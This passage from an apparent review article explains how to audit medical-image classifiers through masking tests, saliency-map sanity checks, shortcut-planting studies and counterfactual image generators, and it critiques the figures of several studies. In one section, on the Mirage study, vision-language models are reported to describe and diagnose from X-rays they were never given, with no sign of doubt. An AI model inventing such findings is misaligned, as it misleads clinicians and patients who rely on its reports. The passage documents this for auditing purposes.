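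Each reader should see the images in a different random order. Geirhos and colleagues warn that tired readers make more mistakes towards the end. If everyone sees the same images last, those mistakes will coincide and raise the error consistency between readers. The type and strength of any alteration should also be random, as in the mammogram study.

Readers should have their usual screens, zoom tools and time, unless the aim is to study vision at a glance. A radiologist who can't zoom may miss microcalcifications because of the display. Makino and colleagues let the radiologists choose their equipment, which is realistic but adds differences between readers. Researchers should also decide whether readers get the patient's history and earlier scans. If readers have these and the model has only the image, a difference in accuracy may come from the extra information.

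Cancer is rare in ordinary screening, so a study with the same share of cancers would need a huge number of exams to include enough cases. Researchers therefore use a higher share. Readers who notice this may report cancer more readily. Comparing each reader's answers on altered and unaltered images largely removes this effect, as long as both sets contain the same share of cancers.

The mix must also include enough negative cases. In one part of Lotfinia and colleagues' test, every X-ray showed the finding in question. A language model that received no images scored 91.8% on this part because it nearly always answered yes. That was 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate vision-language model over the whole test.

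## Testing which parts of the image matter

Removing information from the input is a more direct check than a score, since even a language model without X-rays did well on part of Lotfinia and colleagues' test. An auditor can hide the region that should matter, hide everything else or, if the model also reads text, withhold the image. The first two test the necessity and sufficiency expectations, and all three need only the model's outputs. Heat maps are quicker to make, but an auditor first has to check that they reflect the model at all.

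### Hiding the lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran removal tests on two image collections. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, labelled for pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The second collection, Chákṣu, has 1,345 photographs of the retina labelled for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The relevant regions were the lungs in the X-rays and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in the retinal photographs.

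The researchers made five versions of each collection:

- the full images
- images with the region blacked out along its outline
- images with a rectangle around the region blacked out
- images showing only what is inside the outline
- images showing only what is inside the rectangle

They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, separately on each version and tested every network on all five.

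Blacking out the rectangle around the lungs also removes the heart and most of the chest. Networks trained and tested on the rest of the image still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better when tested without the lungs than with only the lungs. Given only the area inside the lung outline, they scored close to chance or below it for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia.

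The scores without lungs show that the rest of the image contains usable information about the label, but not that a model uses it when the lungs are visible. Some of this information is also medically relevant rather than a shortcut, because the heart lies between the lungs and effusion collects around them, partly outside the lung outline.

The researchers also made heat maps with SHAP, which hides different combinations of patches and gives each patch a share of the resulting change in the score. For the enlarged-heart label, SHAP highlighted a pacemaker in one image and the heart in another that had no pacemaker, so the network may use both a shortcut and an expected feature.

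### Masking at test time or retraining

Retraining on masked images measures how much information the visible part holds, but the retrained network may have learned features that the original never used. Masking only at test time evaluates the original model, but on pictures unlike any it was trained on. A high score still shows that the original model can get the label from what remains, but a low score is ambiguous because the black masks themselves may have caused the errors.

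The original networks did poorly on images showing only the lungs, but networks retrained on such images had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion, so the images still contained useful information about it. The original networks may have relied on other parts of the chest, or the sudden black background may have disrupted their predictions. Either explanation fits what happened when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area step by step. The scores approached those for full images only once the area extended well beyond the lungs.

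On full images from the NIH, networks trained on images without lungs scored 0.51 to 0.63, while those trained on full images scored 0.56 to 0.72. The researchers had expected this, because shortcuts learned at one hospital often don't work at another. But the networks trained without lungs had also never been given images with lungs before, which could by itself lower their scores.

A radiology resident with five years' experience read 75 of the X-rays, 15 from each version. In the images without lungs, he found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are hidden. So the networks were probably using something that doctors would not recognise as evidence. The comparison is rough because it had only one reader, and he had to name the conditions, whereas AUROC measures only how well a network ranks images. A cautious reader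 can miss nearly every case and still rank images better than chance.

### How a mask can give away the label

On the retina photographs, the networks seemed to need the optic disc, as they should:

| Version used for training and testing | AUROC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc blacked out along its outline | 0.58 |
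| Rectangle around the disc blacked out | 0.44 |

But the score for the disc alone is suspicious because it is higher than the score for the full image. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the whole disc. Cutting out the disc along its outline makes the disc's size very easy to measure, but that size alone is not a sign of the disease.

To test this, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the cut-outs for one class of images and left the other class unchanged. The network trained on cut-out discs reached an AUROC of 1.0 even at the smallest enlargement they tried. It may have used the size of the cut-out or the thin ring of tissue that a larger cut-out reveals around the disc, but in either case it was responding to the mask.

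Lung masks can leak the label in the same way. The lungs' outline curves around the heart, so blacking out the lungs still shows roughly how large the heart is. Fluid at the bottom of a lung may also shorten the software's outline. Using a rectangular mask hides the curve, but the rectangle's height and width still vary between patients.

An auditor can avoid this by using one rectangle, large enough for every patient, in the same position on every image. If that hides too much, the auditor can train a network on the masks alone, drawn as white shapes on black, as a control. If this network can predict the label, the masks leak information about it, and the network's AUROC roughly indicates how much.

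### Models that describe missing images

A vision-language model that is asked about an X-ray but not given one should say that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models often describe an image anyway. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, and sent the questions without images to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

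Every model described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a missing brain scan.

Another instance of GPT-5 judged which answers admitted that the image was missing. The researchers sent the questions through the programming interface (API) and noticed that the ordinary chat versions admitted it more often. But a hospital system would probably use the API, where a failed upload could go unnoticed.

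The models also answered many questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues compared four models on six benchmarks, with and without images, and divided the second accuracy by the first:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Each model's average mirage score was between 70% and 80%. These scores overstate the problem because they don't correct for lucky guesses. A model that answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies gives a fairer figure. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five-option medical questions, this lowers GPT-5.1's score from 67% to 52%.

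The paper gives enough detail to work out three models' accuracies on three benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects. The last column includes only the questions that none of the three models answered correctly without images.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
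| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

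Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them in every case they tested. In these figures, that is not true for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks, where images added 36.7 and 39.9 percentage points.

The last column also needs careful interpretation. Removing the compromised questions left about a quarter of each benchmark. With five options, three models guessing independently would eliminate about half the questions by luck. The remaining questions include many whose wording led all three models to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing on MicroVQA. The reduced benchmarks are suitable only for comparing these models with each other, which is the only way the researchers use them.

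To show how much the text can reveal about the answers, the team trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists had not trained on questions from the same source, so their lower score reflects the benchmark's design more than their skill.

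An auditor who withholds images should not tell the model that they are missing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without saying so. Telling the model can therefore lead an auditor to underestimate how much it gets from the text.

As with the hidden lungs, a correct answer without the image does not show that the model ignores the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tests whether the model ignores the image by comparing its answers to the same question with and without it, and counts nearly identical answers as a mirage. But most reports on healthy lungs read alike, so this test could also count a correct description of a normal X-ray as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which trains models to refuse invalid images, also uses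 blank images, wrong images of the same kind and unrelated images. For an audit, the wrong image of the same kind is the most useful, as in Lotfinia and colleagues' swap test.

### How a gradient heat map works

Removal tests need someone to choose a region. A heat map covers the whole image at once, and the simplest kind uses the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast the model's score for a label would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The software calculates this for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network's layers, then colours the pixels with the largest values.

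The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be zero for a feature that the model depends on completely. Suppose a drain detector's score is 2d, up to a maximum of 1, where d is the visibility of the drain from 0 to 1. If the drain is clear (d = 1), making it slightly fainter leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero, but erasing the drain would lower the score to 0. Integrated gradients, a variant, solves this by fading the image in from a blank one and adding up the gradients along the way. It attributes the full score of 1 to the drain.

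Grad-CAM, another common variant, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer contains a set of coarse grids, Aᵏ, each recording where one learned pattern appears. *CheXseg* (2021), which uses Grad-CAM to outline disease on chest X-rays, gives the formula:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The weight αₖ is the average gradient of the score with respect to grid k, so patterns that raise the score get more weight. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, and the software then enlarges the result to fit the image. The grids in *CheXseg* could be as coarse as 3 by 3 cells, so the smooth patches of colour on a Grad-CAM map look more precise than they are.

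### Randomising the weights or the labels

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

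Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

With integrated gradients, the map's positive and negative values stopped matching the original almost as soon as the model's top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have thought it was reliable.

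Two papers from 2021 qualify these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* also found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights, but that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the outcome also depends on the images. If a photograph contains only a bird, almost any map will highlight the bird. The researchers therefore used images with two objects and trained a separate network to identify each. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images and passed the check.

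An auditor should therefore repeat the weight test on the images under audit, preferably ones that contain both an expected feature and the suspected shortcut. Passing is a minimal requirement, since it shows only that the map depends on the weights.

### Planting a shortcut

A harder test is to build a model with a known shortcut and see whether the map reveals it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which show a child's stage of growth, the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from before puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding one changed its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

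They then measured how similar the maps in each pair were, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.

| Maps compared (hand X-rays) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
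| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network did not use it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence on its own that the network relies on the tag.

The third row simulates an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. The results clearly support this for guided backpropagation, but the other three methods gave maps that were only weakly similar. To tell whether that difference could have warned an auditor, it would have to be compared with the difference between two normal networks. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the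 four methods found it reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) studies the same problem with a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected.

They also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had heard about possible shortcuts beforehand. These are the median ratings for the classifier that relied on one:

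| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made participants slightly more doubtful of the classifier but did not lead them to reject it, even with a warning. The participants were not specialists in the images they judged. A radiologist might notice a highlighted hospital tag more readily, but expertise would not help with a shortcut that has no recognizable form.

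### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, October 2022) compared heat maps with the regions that radiologists mark. It tested seven methods on ten common findings, and all seven did consistently worse than radiologists, Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes, according to the journal's summary. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the model was more confident.

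*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) gives more recent figures, counting a hit when the hottest point of the map falls inside the reference outline. On 520 findings, Grad-CAM hit 57.5% of the time for a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer. Radiologists, who marked the most representative point, hit 88.8%. The DenseNet's figure for enlarged hearts at the NIH was 96.4%, but a fixed dot in the middle of the chest might do nearly as well, because the heart is large and always in about the same place. An auditor should report the score of such a dot alongside the map's.

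*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports much better agreement, with hits in 91% of 912 images and an average overlap of 0.72. Overlap is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover. In the same study, radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with the heat maps, but they always read the scans without the maps first, so some of the gain may come from seeing each scan twice.

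Low agreement with the outlines may mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that it correctly shows the model relying on areas outside them. An accurate map of a model that relies on hospital lettering should miss the lungs, and would therefore score poorly on this test. *MedicalPatchNet* removes some of this ambiguity by scoring small patches of the X-ray separately and combining the scores, so its map shows the actual calculation. Its AUROC over ten findings was 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary network, so the clearer design performed almost as well on this data.

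### Comparing region rankings between models

All of these checks examine one map at a time, and somebody has to recognise what it highlights. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, present OSCAR, a method for shortcuts that people cannot see. It tests whether a model relies on signs of a recorded attribute, such as sex:

1. Take the network under audit and train two more. One, the reference, learns the same diagnosis from data in which the attribute is balanced. The other learns to predict the attribute.
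2. Make a heat map from each network for every test image.
3. Divide the images into regions, rank the regions by their average heat, and take each region's median rank over all images.
4. Compare the three rankings.

If the audited network uses signs of sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex network. But the two might also agree because both find the middle of the chest useful, as any network would. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes whatever each shares with the reference. If r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and T, S and B stand for the audited, sex and reference networks:

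partial correlation = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Suppose the correlation between the two networks, r_TS, is 0.8. If each network correlates 0.5 with the reference, the partial correlation controlling for the reference is 0.73, so most of the agreement is specific to sex. If they correlate 0.9 and 0.85 with the reference, the partial correlation is 0.15, and the reference explains nearly all of the agreement.

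Achara and colleagues tested this by training networks on 5,000 chest X-rays of women, nearly all showing pleural effusion, and 5,000 of men, nearly all without it. The partial correlations were 0.76 to 0.92, compared with 0.85 to 0.97 in a similar test on faces, with hair colour as the label, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the values fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. Training a new last layer to predict sex, the common check that Glocker and colleagues criticised, would not have revealed this. For one of the X-ray networks, it gave an AUROC of 0.924 with the skewed data and 0.909 with balanced data.

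OSCAR also identifies the regions that contribute most to the correlation. To test these regions, the team weakened their influence inside the face network and strengthened that of the regions linked to hair colour. Accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they shifted the map of regions to the wrong places, that group's accuracy averaged 21.1%. On X-rays, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% with one network and fell slightly with another. The signs of sex were spread across most of the X-ray. The researchers suggest that shadows from breast tissue partly explain this, but they did not test it.

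OSCAR requires a recorded attribute, images that are aligned with each other, and sound heat maps. Its significance tests also overstate the evidence because they treat up to 256 regions as independent. For one of the networks, the Grad-CAM maps start as a grid of only 49 cells, and neighbouring cells tend to be similar. The size of the correlation, and whether it falls when the data are balanced, are better guides than the p-value.

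### When a heat map counts as evidence

A heat map is best used to decide which parts of an image to alter. If a map of a pneumothorax model highlights a chest drain, an auditor can erase the drain, then erase patches of the same size elsewhere in the image, and compare how much the score changes. If erasing the drain changes the score far more than erasing the other patches does, across many patients, that is good evidence that the model relies on the drain. DeGrave and colleagues followed up their heat maps this way by swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

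If the feature can't be altered cleanly, a map can still support a suspicion, provided that the method behind it has passed the weight test on similar images. The method must also highlight a planted copy of the shortcut in a network that uses the shortcut, but not in one that doesn't. Even then, the map identifies only a location. If it highlights the optic disc, the model could be measuring the cup or the size of the disc.

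A map with nothing suspicious on it is not enough to show that a model relies on sensible features. Scanner noise covers the whole image, so a model that relies on it may produce a map that looks much like a good model's.

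## Altering images and asking specialists what changed

A heat map identifies only a location, so it cannot separate the effects of a mole's colour, border and size. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues made three kinds of heat map for a classifier of mole images (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). The maps suggested only that the classifier might rely on the mole, and the three kinds did not consistently support even that.

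The team learned far more from counterfactual images, which are realistic copies of an image, altered to change the model's output. If the copy that the classifier scores as benign has lighter pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin than the original, the classifier probably uses both features.

DeGrave (2024) points out in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that manual editing is the simplest way to make an altered copy of an image. But an editor has to suspect a feature, such as a chest drain, before erasing it. A generative model, which produces new images, can instead learn which changes move the classifier's score, and specialists can then describe what changed.

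### Training a generator against a classifier

DeGrave and colleagues adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. It trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator, while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. The generator takes an image and a target score and produces an altered image. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The method divides the range of scores into ten bands and uses the middle of each band as a target, so an auditor can request one version of a mole image that scores about 0.05 and another that scores about 0.95.

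Training adjusts the generator to reduce a total penalty:

L = L_realism + L_target + 3 × L_reconstruction

- L_realism is high when the discriminator recognises the altered image as generated.
- L_target is high when the classifier's score for the altered image is far from the requested one.
- L_reconstruction is high when the generator cannot turn the altered image back into the original.

The team chose the factor of 3 by trial and error, lowering it from the 100 used in the original version of the method until people could see the changes but the mole still looked like the same mole. The alterations are therefore larger than the smallest ones that would change the classifier's answer.

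The reconstruction term does not rule out irrelevant changes, because the generator can make one and then undo it when reconstructing the original image. The original discriminator rewarded some of these changes because it compared each generated image only with real images that had received the requested score. If high-scoring moles tended to have a ruler beside them, adding a ruler made a generated image harder to distinguish from the real ones, whether or not the classifier used rulers. DeGrave and colleagues' discriminator compares generated images with all real images, which removes this incentive.

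The researchers tested the fix with an irrelevant mark, a red dot in the corner of the image. They trained a classifier on images without it, so the classifier would not have learned to use the dot. Then they added the dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training set. The generator altered the dot with the old discriminator but not with the new one.

The team also compared a benign-scoring copy of each mole image with a malignant-scoring copy of the same image, instead of comparing either with the original. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, the blur appears in both copies and doesn't show up as a difference.

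This method is slow, since each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card. It also needs the classifier's parameters, because the generator learns from how the score responds to each pixel, and several developers refused to share those of their classifiers.

### Five classifiers and two dermatologists

The audit covered five melanoma classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known 2017 network that its developers had presented as performing at the level of dermatologists
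- ModelDerm 2018, an academic network with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma, a smartphone app for the public
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), another smartphone app
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition, with three networks instead of 90

DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection had 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope (dermoscopic images), and the other had 889 ordinary photographs. Both contained only melanomas and lesions that resemble them. None of the classifiers did well on a third collection of 282 photographs that could not have been in their training data, so the audited models were fairly weak.

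The team then kept a pair of images only if the two fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold and two dermatologists found no visible artefacts in either. To keep the classifiers comparable, the team used only moles whose pairs passed for all five. This left 92 photographs, and the team took 100 dermoscopic images to match. The results therefore describe moles that all five generators could alter convincingly, which may not be typical.

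Each of the 192 moles gave one pair of images per classifier, or 960 pairs for the five classifiers. Two dermatologists, both co-authors of the study with six years' experience each, judged every pair independently. They worked in sets of 20 that took about half an hour, or roughly 24 hours each in total. The software shuffled the pairs and the order within each pair, so the dermatologists did not know which classifier they were auditing or which image it had scored as malignant.

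For each pair, the dermatologists first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma. They then listed every difference in their own words and noted which image showed more of it. After each dermatologist had reviewed 100 pairs, the team grouped similar answers into a menu, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one entry. The dermatologists could still type in anything new.

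### Which features moved the scores

| Feature | Effect on the melanoma score | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Higher | All classifiers, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually higher | Both kinds of image |
| Atypical pigment network | Higher | DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, dermoscopic images |
| Prominent skin grooves | Lower | Scanoma and ModelDerm |
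| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually lower in dermoscopic images, sometimes higher in photographs | Varied |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Lower for DeepDerm, higher for Scanoma | Mainly dermoscopic images |
| Darker surrounding skin | Higher | All classifiers in photographs, most often SIIM-ISIC |

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. Dermatologists use this feature themselves, along with the number of colours and irregular pigment networks, so a classifier would be expected to use them too. ModelDerm had learned only from ordinary photographs, which may explain why it treated dark pigment in dermoscopic images as a sign of a benign mole.

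The features of the surrounding skin are harder to judge, because DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature establishing them as signs of melanoma. Brown spots may indicate sun damage or age, hair may show where on the body the mole is, and skin grooves may reflect any of these. All three belong on the undecided list. The pink tint often covered the whole image, as a change in lighting or camera settings would, so it is almost certainly a shortcut.

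In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a classifier might come to use hair if its training images happened to include many melanomas on hairy skin. That would explain why hair might raise the melanoma score, but in dermoscopic images hair usually went with a lower score, which would require hair to be more common in the benign training images.

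The dermatologists and the classifiers generally agreed on which image of a pair looked more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm, whose agreement was worse than chance on dermoscopic images (a negative Cohen's kappa) and poor on photographs. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most on both collections, though other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. Apparently, a classifier can respond to the right features but still weigh them badly or lack others it needs.

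The frequencies don't measure how strongly a feature affects the score, because they also depend on how many moles have the feature, which changes the generator makes easily, and how noticeable those changes are. The directions assigned to rarer features are also uncertain. The team assigned a direction when one kind of image showed more of the feature at least about twice as often as the other. If the dermatologists noted a feature ten times and it had no true direction, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would still occur about a third of the time.

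### Checking the pink tint another way

DeGrave and colleagues could test the pink tint without a generator, because software can change an image's colour and leave everything else the same. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount in many directions, such as towards pink, green or blue, and recorded how each classifier's score changed.

DeepDerm gave pinker images lower scores, and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the altered pairs had suggested. Equally large shifts towards other colours served as controls. A classifier that reacted badly to any unfamiliar tint would not have shown the same pattern.

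The check also shows that how often dermatologists note a feature is a poor guide to how strongly it affects a model's score. They noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs. But DeepDerm's score changed the most, dropping by 0.17 on average, which could easily move a melanoma below the threshold.

The team tested only colour this way. They knew of no reliable way to add or remove a feature such as an atypical pigment network without changing the rest of the image, so most of the other findings depend on the generators. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023) is the journal version of the study.

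### What dermatologists can't see or separate

Free-text answers suit an audit that looks for features nobody specified in advance. A checklist based on the ABCDE rule would have given dermatologists nowhere to record skin grooves or a pink tint.

But people can report only what they notice and can name. As DeGrave points out, networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult. Other researchers tried to explain this with hand-designed visual features, which accounted for only part of the networks' accuracy. A generator might alter such a signal without either dermatologist noticing. An auditor should look closely at pairs in which the score crossed the threshold but nobody described a convincing difference.

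A change made by the generator can also have several possible causes that a specialist would want to tell apart. The darker surrounding skin in the photographs scored as malignant could represent a darker skin tone, dimmer lighting or a different camera setting. In some pairs the darkening was limited to the edge of the mole or to areas in shadow, and in others it covered the skin more evenly. The SIIM-ISIC model, which showed the darkening most often, had been trained only on light skin.

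DeGrave and colleagues consider all of these explanations worrying. If the classifiers respond to skin tone, they may give more false alarms for people with dark skin. If they respond to lighting, the effect may still differ by skin tone, because manufacturers have often designed cameras to reproduce light skin well. Photographing the same mole at several exposures would help separate the effects of lighting and skin tone, since the patient's skin stays the same.

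Finally, the generator is trained on a particular collection of images, so an auditor can learn little from it about features that are rare in that collection. The researchers give the example of patches stuck to the skin.

### Whether specialists believe the altered images

If the altered images look artificial, specialists may end up describing the generator's mistakes. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) tested how realistic their images looked and whether the changes made medical sense. They used retinal photographs and classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

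Their generator was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The software adds noise to a photograph and lets the model remove it step by step. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the other diagnosis, while a distance penalty pulls it back towards the original. The strength of that penalty matters a great deal. These are the shares of images that failed to change the classifier's answer:

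| Distance penalty | Healthy to diseased | Diseased to healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 14.0% |
| 0.7 | 4.1% | 27.0% |

At 0.2, the model removed lesions more completely but also redrew blood vessels, so the researchers settled on 0.5. At 0.5, traces of lesions remained mostly in images of advanced disease, so an audit that discards failed edits may reveal the least about the sickest patients.

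Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tested the realism of the altered images by trying to pick out the altered photograph from a set of three, with up to 20 seconds per set. They were right 36.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The 95% interval runs up to 41.1%, at which people would have recognised only about 12% of the altered images and guessed the rest. With images from an older method, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time.

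Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 altered photographs for disease serious enough to refer. They were right on 81% of the real images and 78% of the altered ones. With only 100 answers in each group, the true drop could be as large as 14 points. The researchers had also chosen altered images that most people had mistaken for real. The result suggests that the edits contained recognisable disease, but they may also have contained other changes, because the ophthalmologists weren't asked to list other differences.

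Altered cross-section scans of the retina were less convincing. Ophthalmologists spotted 66.7% of the scans that the diffusion model had altered to look healthy. It had filled in abnormal gaps with normal-looking tissue but left the retina at the wrong thickness. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned texture and ignored thickness, though the diffusion model could also have caused the error. An unrealistic edit may therefore be a clue about the classifier, and is worth examining before an auditor discards it.

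An ordinary classifier's gradients often produced changes that people could barely see, especially when adding disease. The researchers therefore combined them with gradients from a second classifier, trained to resist tiny misleading changes to its input. This made the lesions visible, but it complicates audits because some of what people see may reflect the second classifier instead of the one under audit.

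### Adding a chosen finding to an X-ray

An auditor who suspects a problem can choose what to change in the image instead of leaving the choice to the classifier. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a finding to a chest X-ray from a short text description. The tool combines two existing image generators, needs no further training, and takes less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. It works independently of the audited model, so the auditor needs only that model's outputs.

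Two readers assessed 800 edited X-rays, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal images. They judged 745 (93%) realistic. Six findings appeared as requested in 89% to 99% of cases. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in 76% and 70%, and the researchers dropped them.

They then gave four existing models pairs of X-rays, each made up of a normal original and a copy with one added finding. Adding one finding tended to raise the scores for others. In Ark+, a large general-purpose model that was the least affected overall, an added lung mass raised the score for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points, relative to that model's usual scores. Cooke and colleagues conclude that all four models probably use unrelated diseases as shortcuts, in effect treating signs of one disease as evidence of others.

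Some of these rises could have other causes. RoentMod often enlarged the heart when prompted to add something else, in 92% of images with added oedema (fluid in the lungs) and in 35% to 50% of those with other findings. A model that reports an enlarged heart after RoentMod adds a hernia may therefore be right. The comparison also lacked a control for the editing itself. Oedema scores from Ark+ and the other general-purpose model, ElixrB, rose whatever RoentMod added, which could be due to a shortcut or to faint traces the generator left in the images.

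Heat maps gave some independent support for one of the models. When that model scored an unrelated disease, its heat map changed at the added finding rather than where the disease would normally appear.

Percentile points can also exaggerate the effect. If most X-rays score close to zero for hernia, a tiny increase in one image's score can move it past half of them while leaving it far below the threshold for a diagnosis.

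### Retraining with edited images

Cooke and colleagues trained a new network on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared its AUROC with that of an existing network trained only on real NIH images, both on other NIH images and on PadChest, a Spanish collection:

| Finding | NIH, real only | NIH, real and synthetic | PadChest, real only | PadChest, real and synthetic |
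|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
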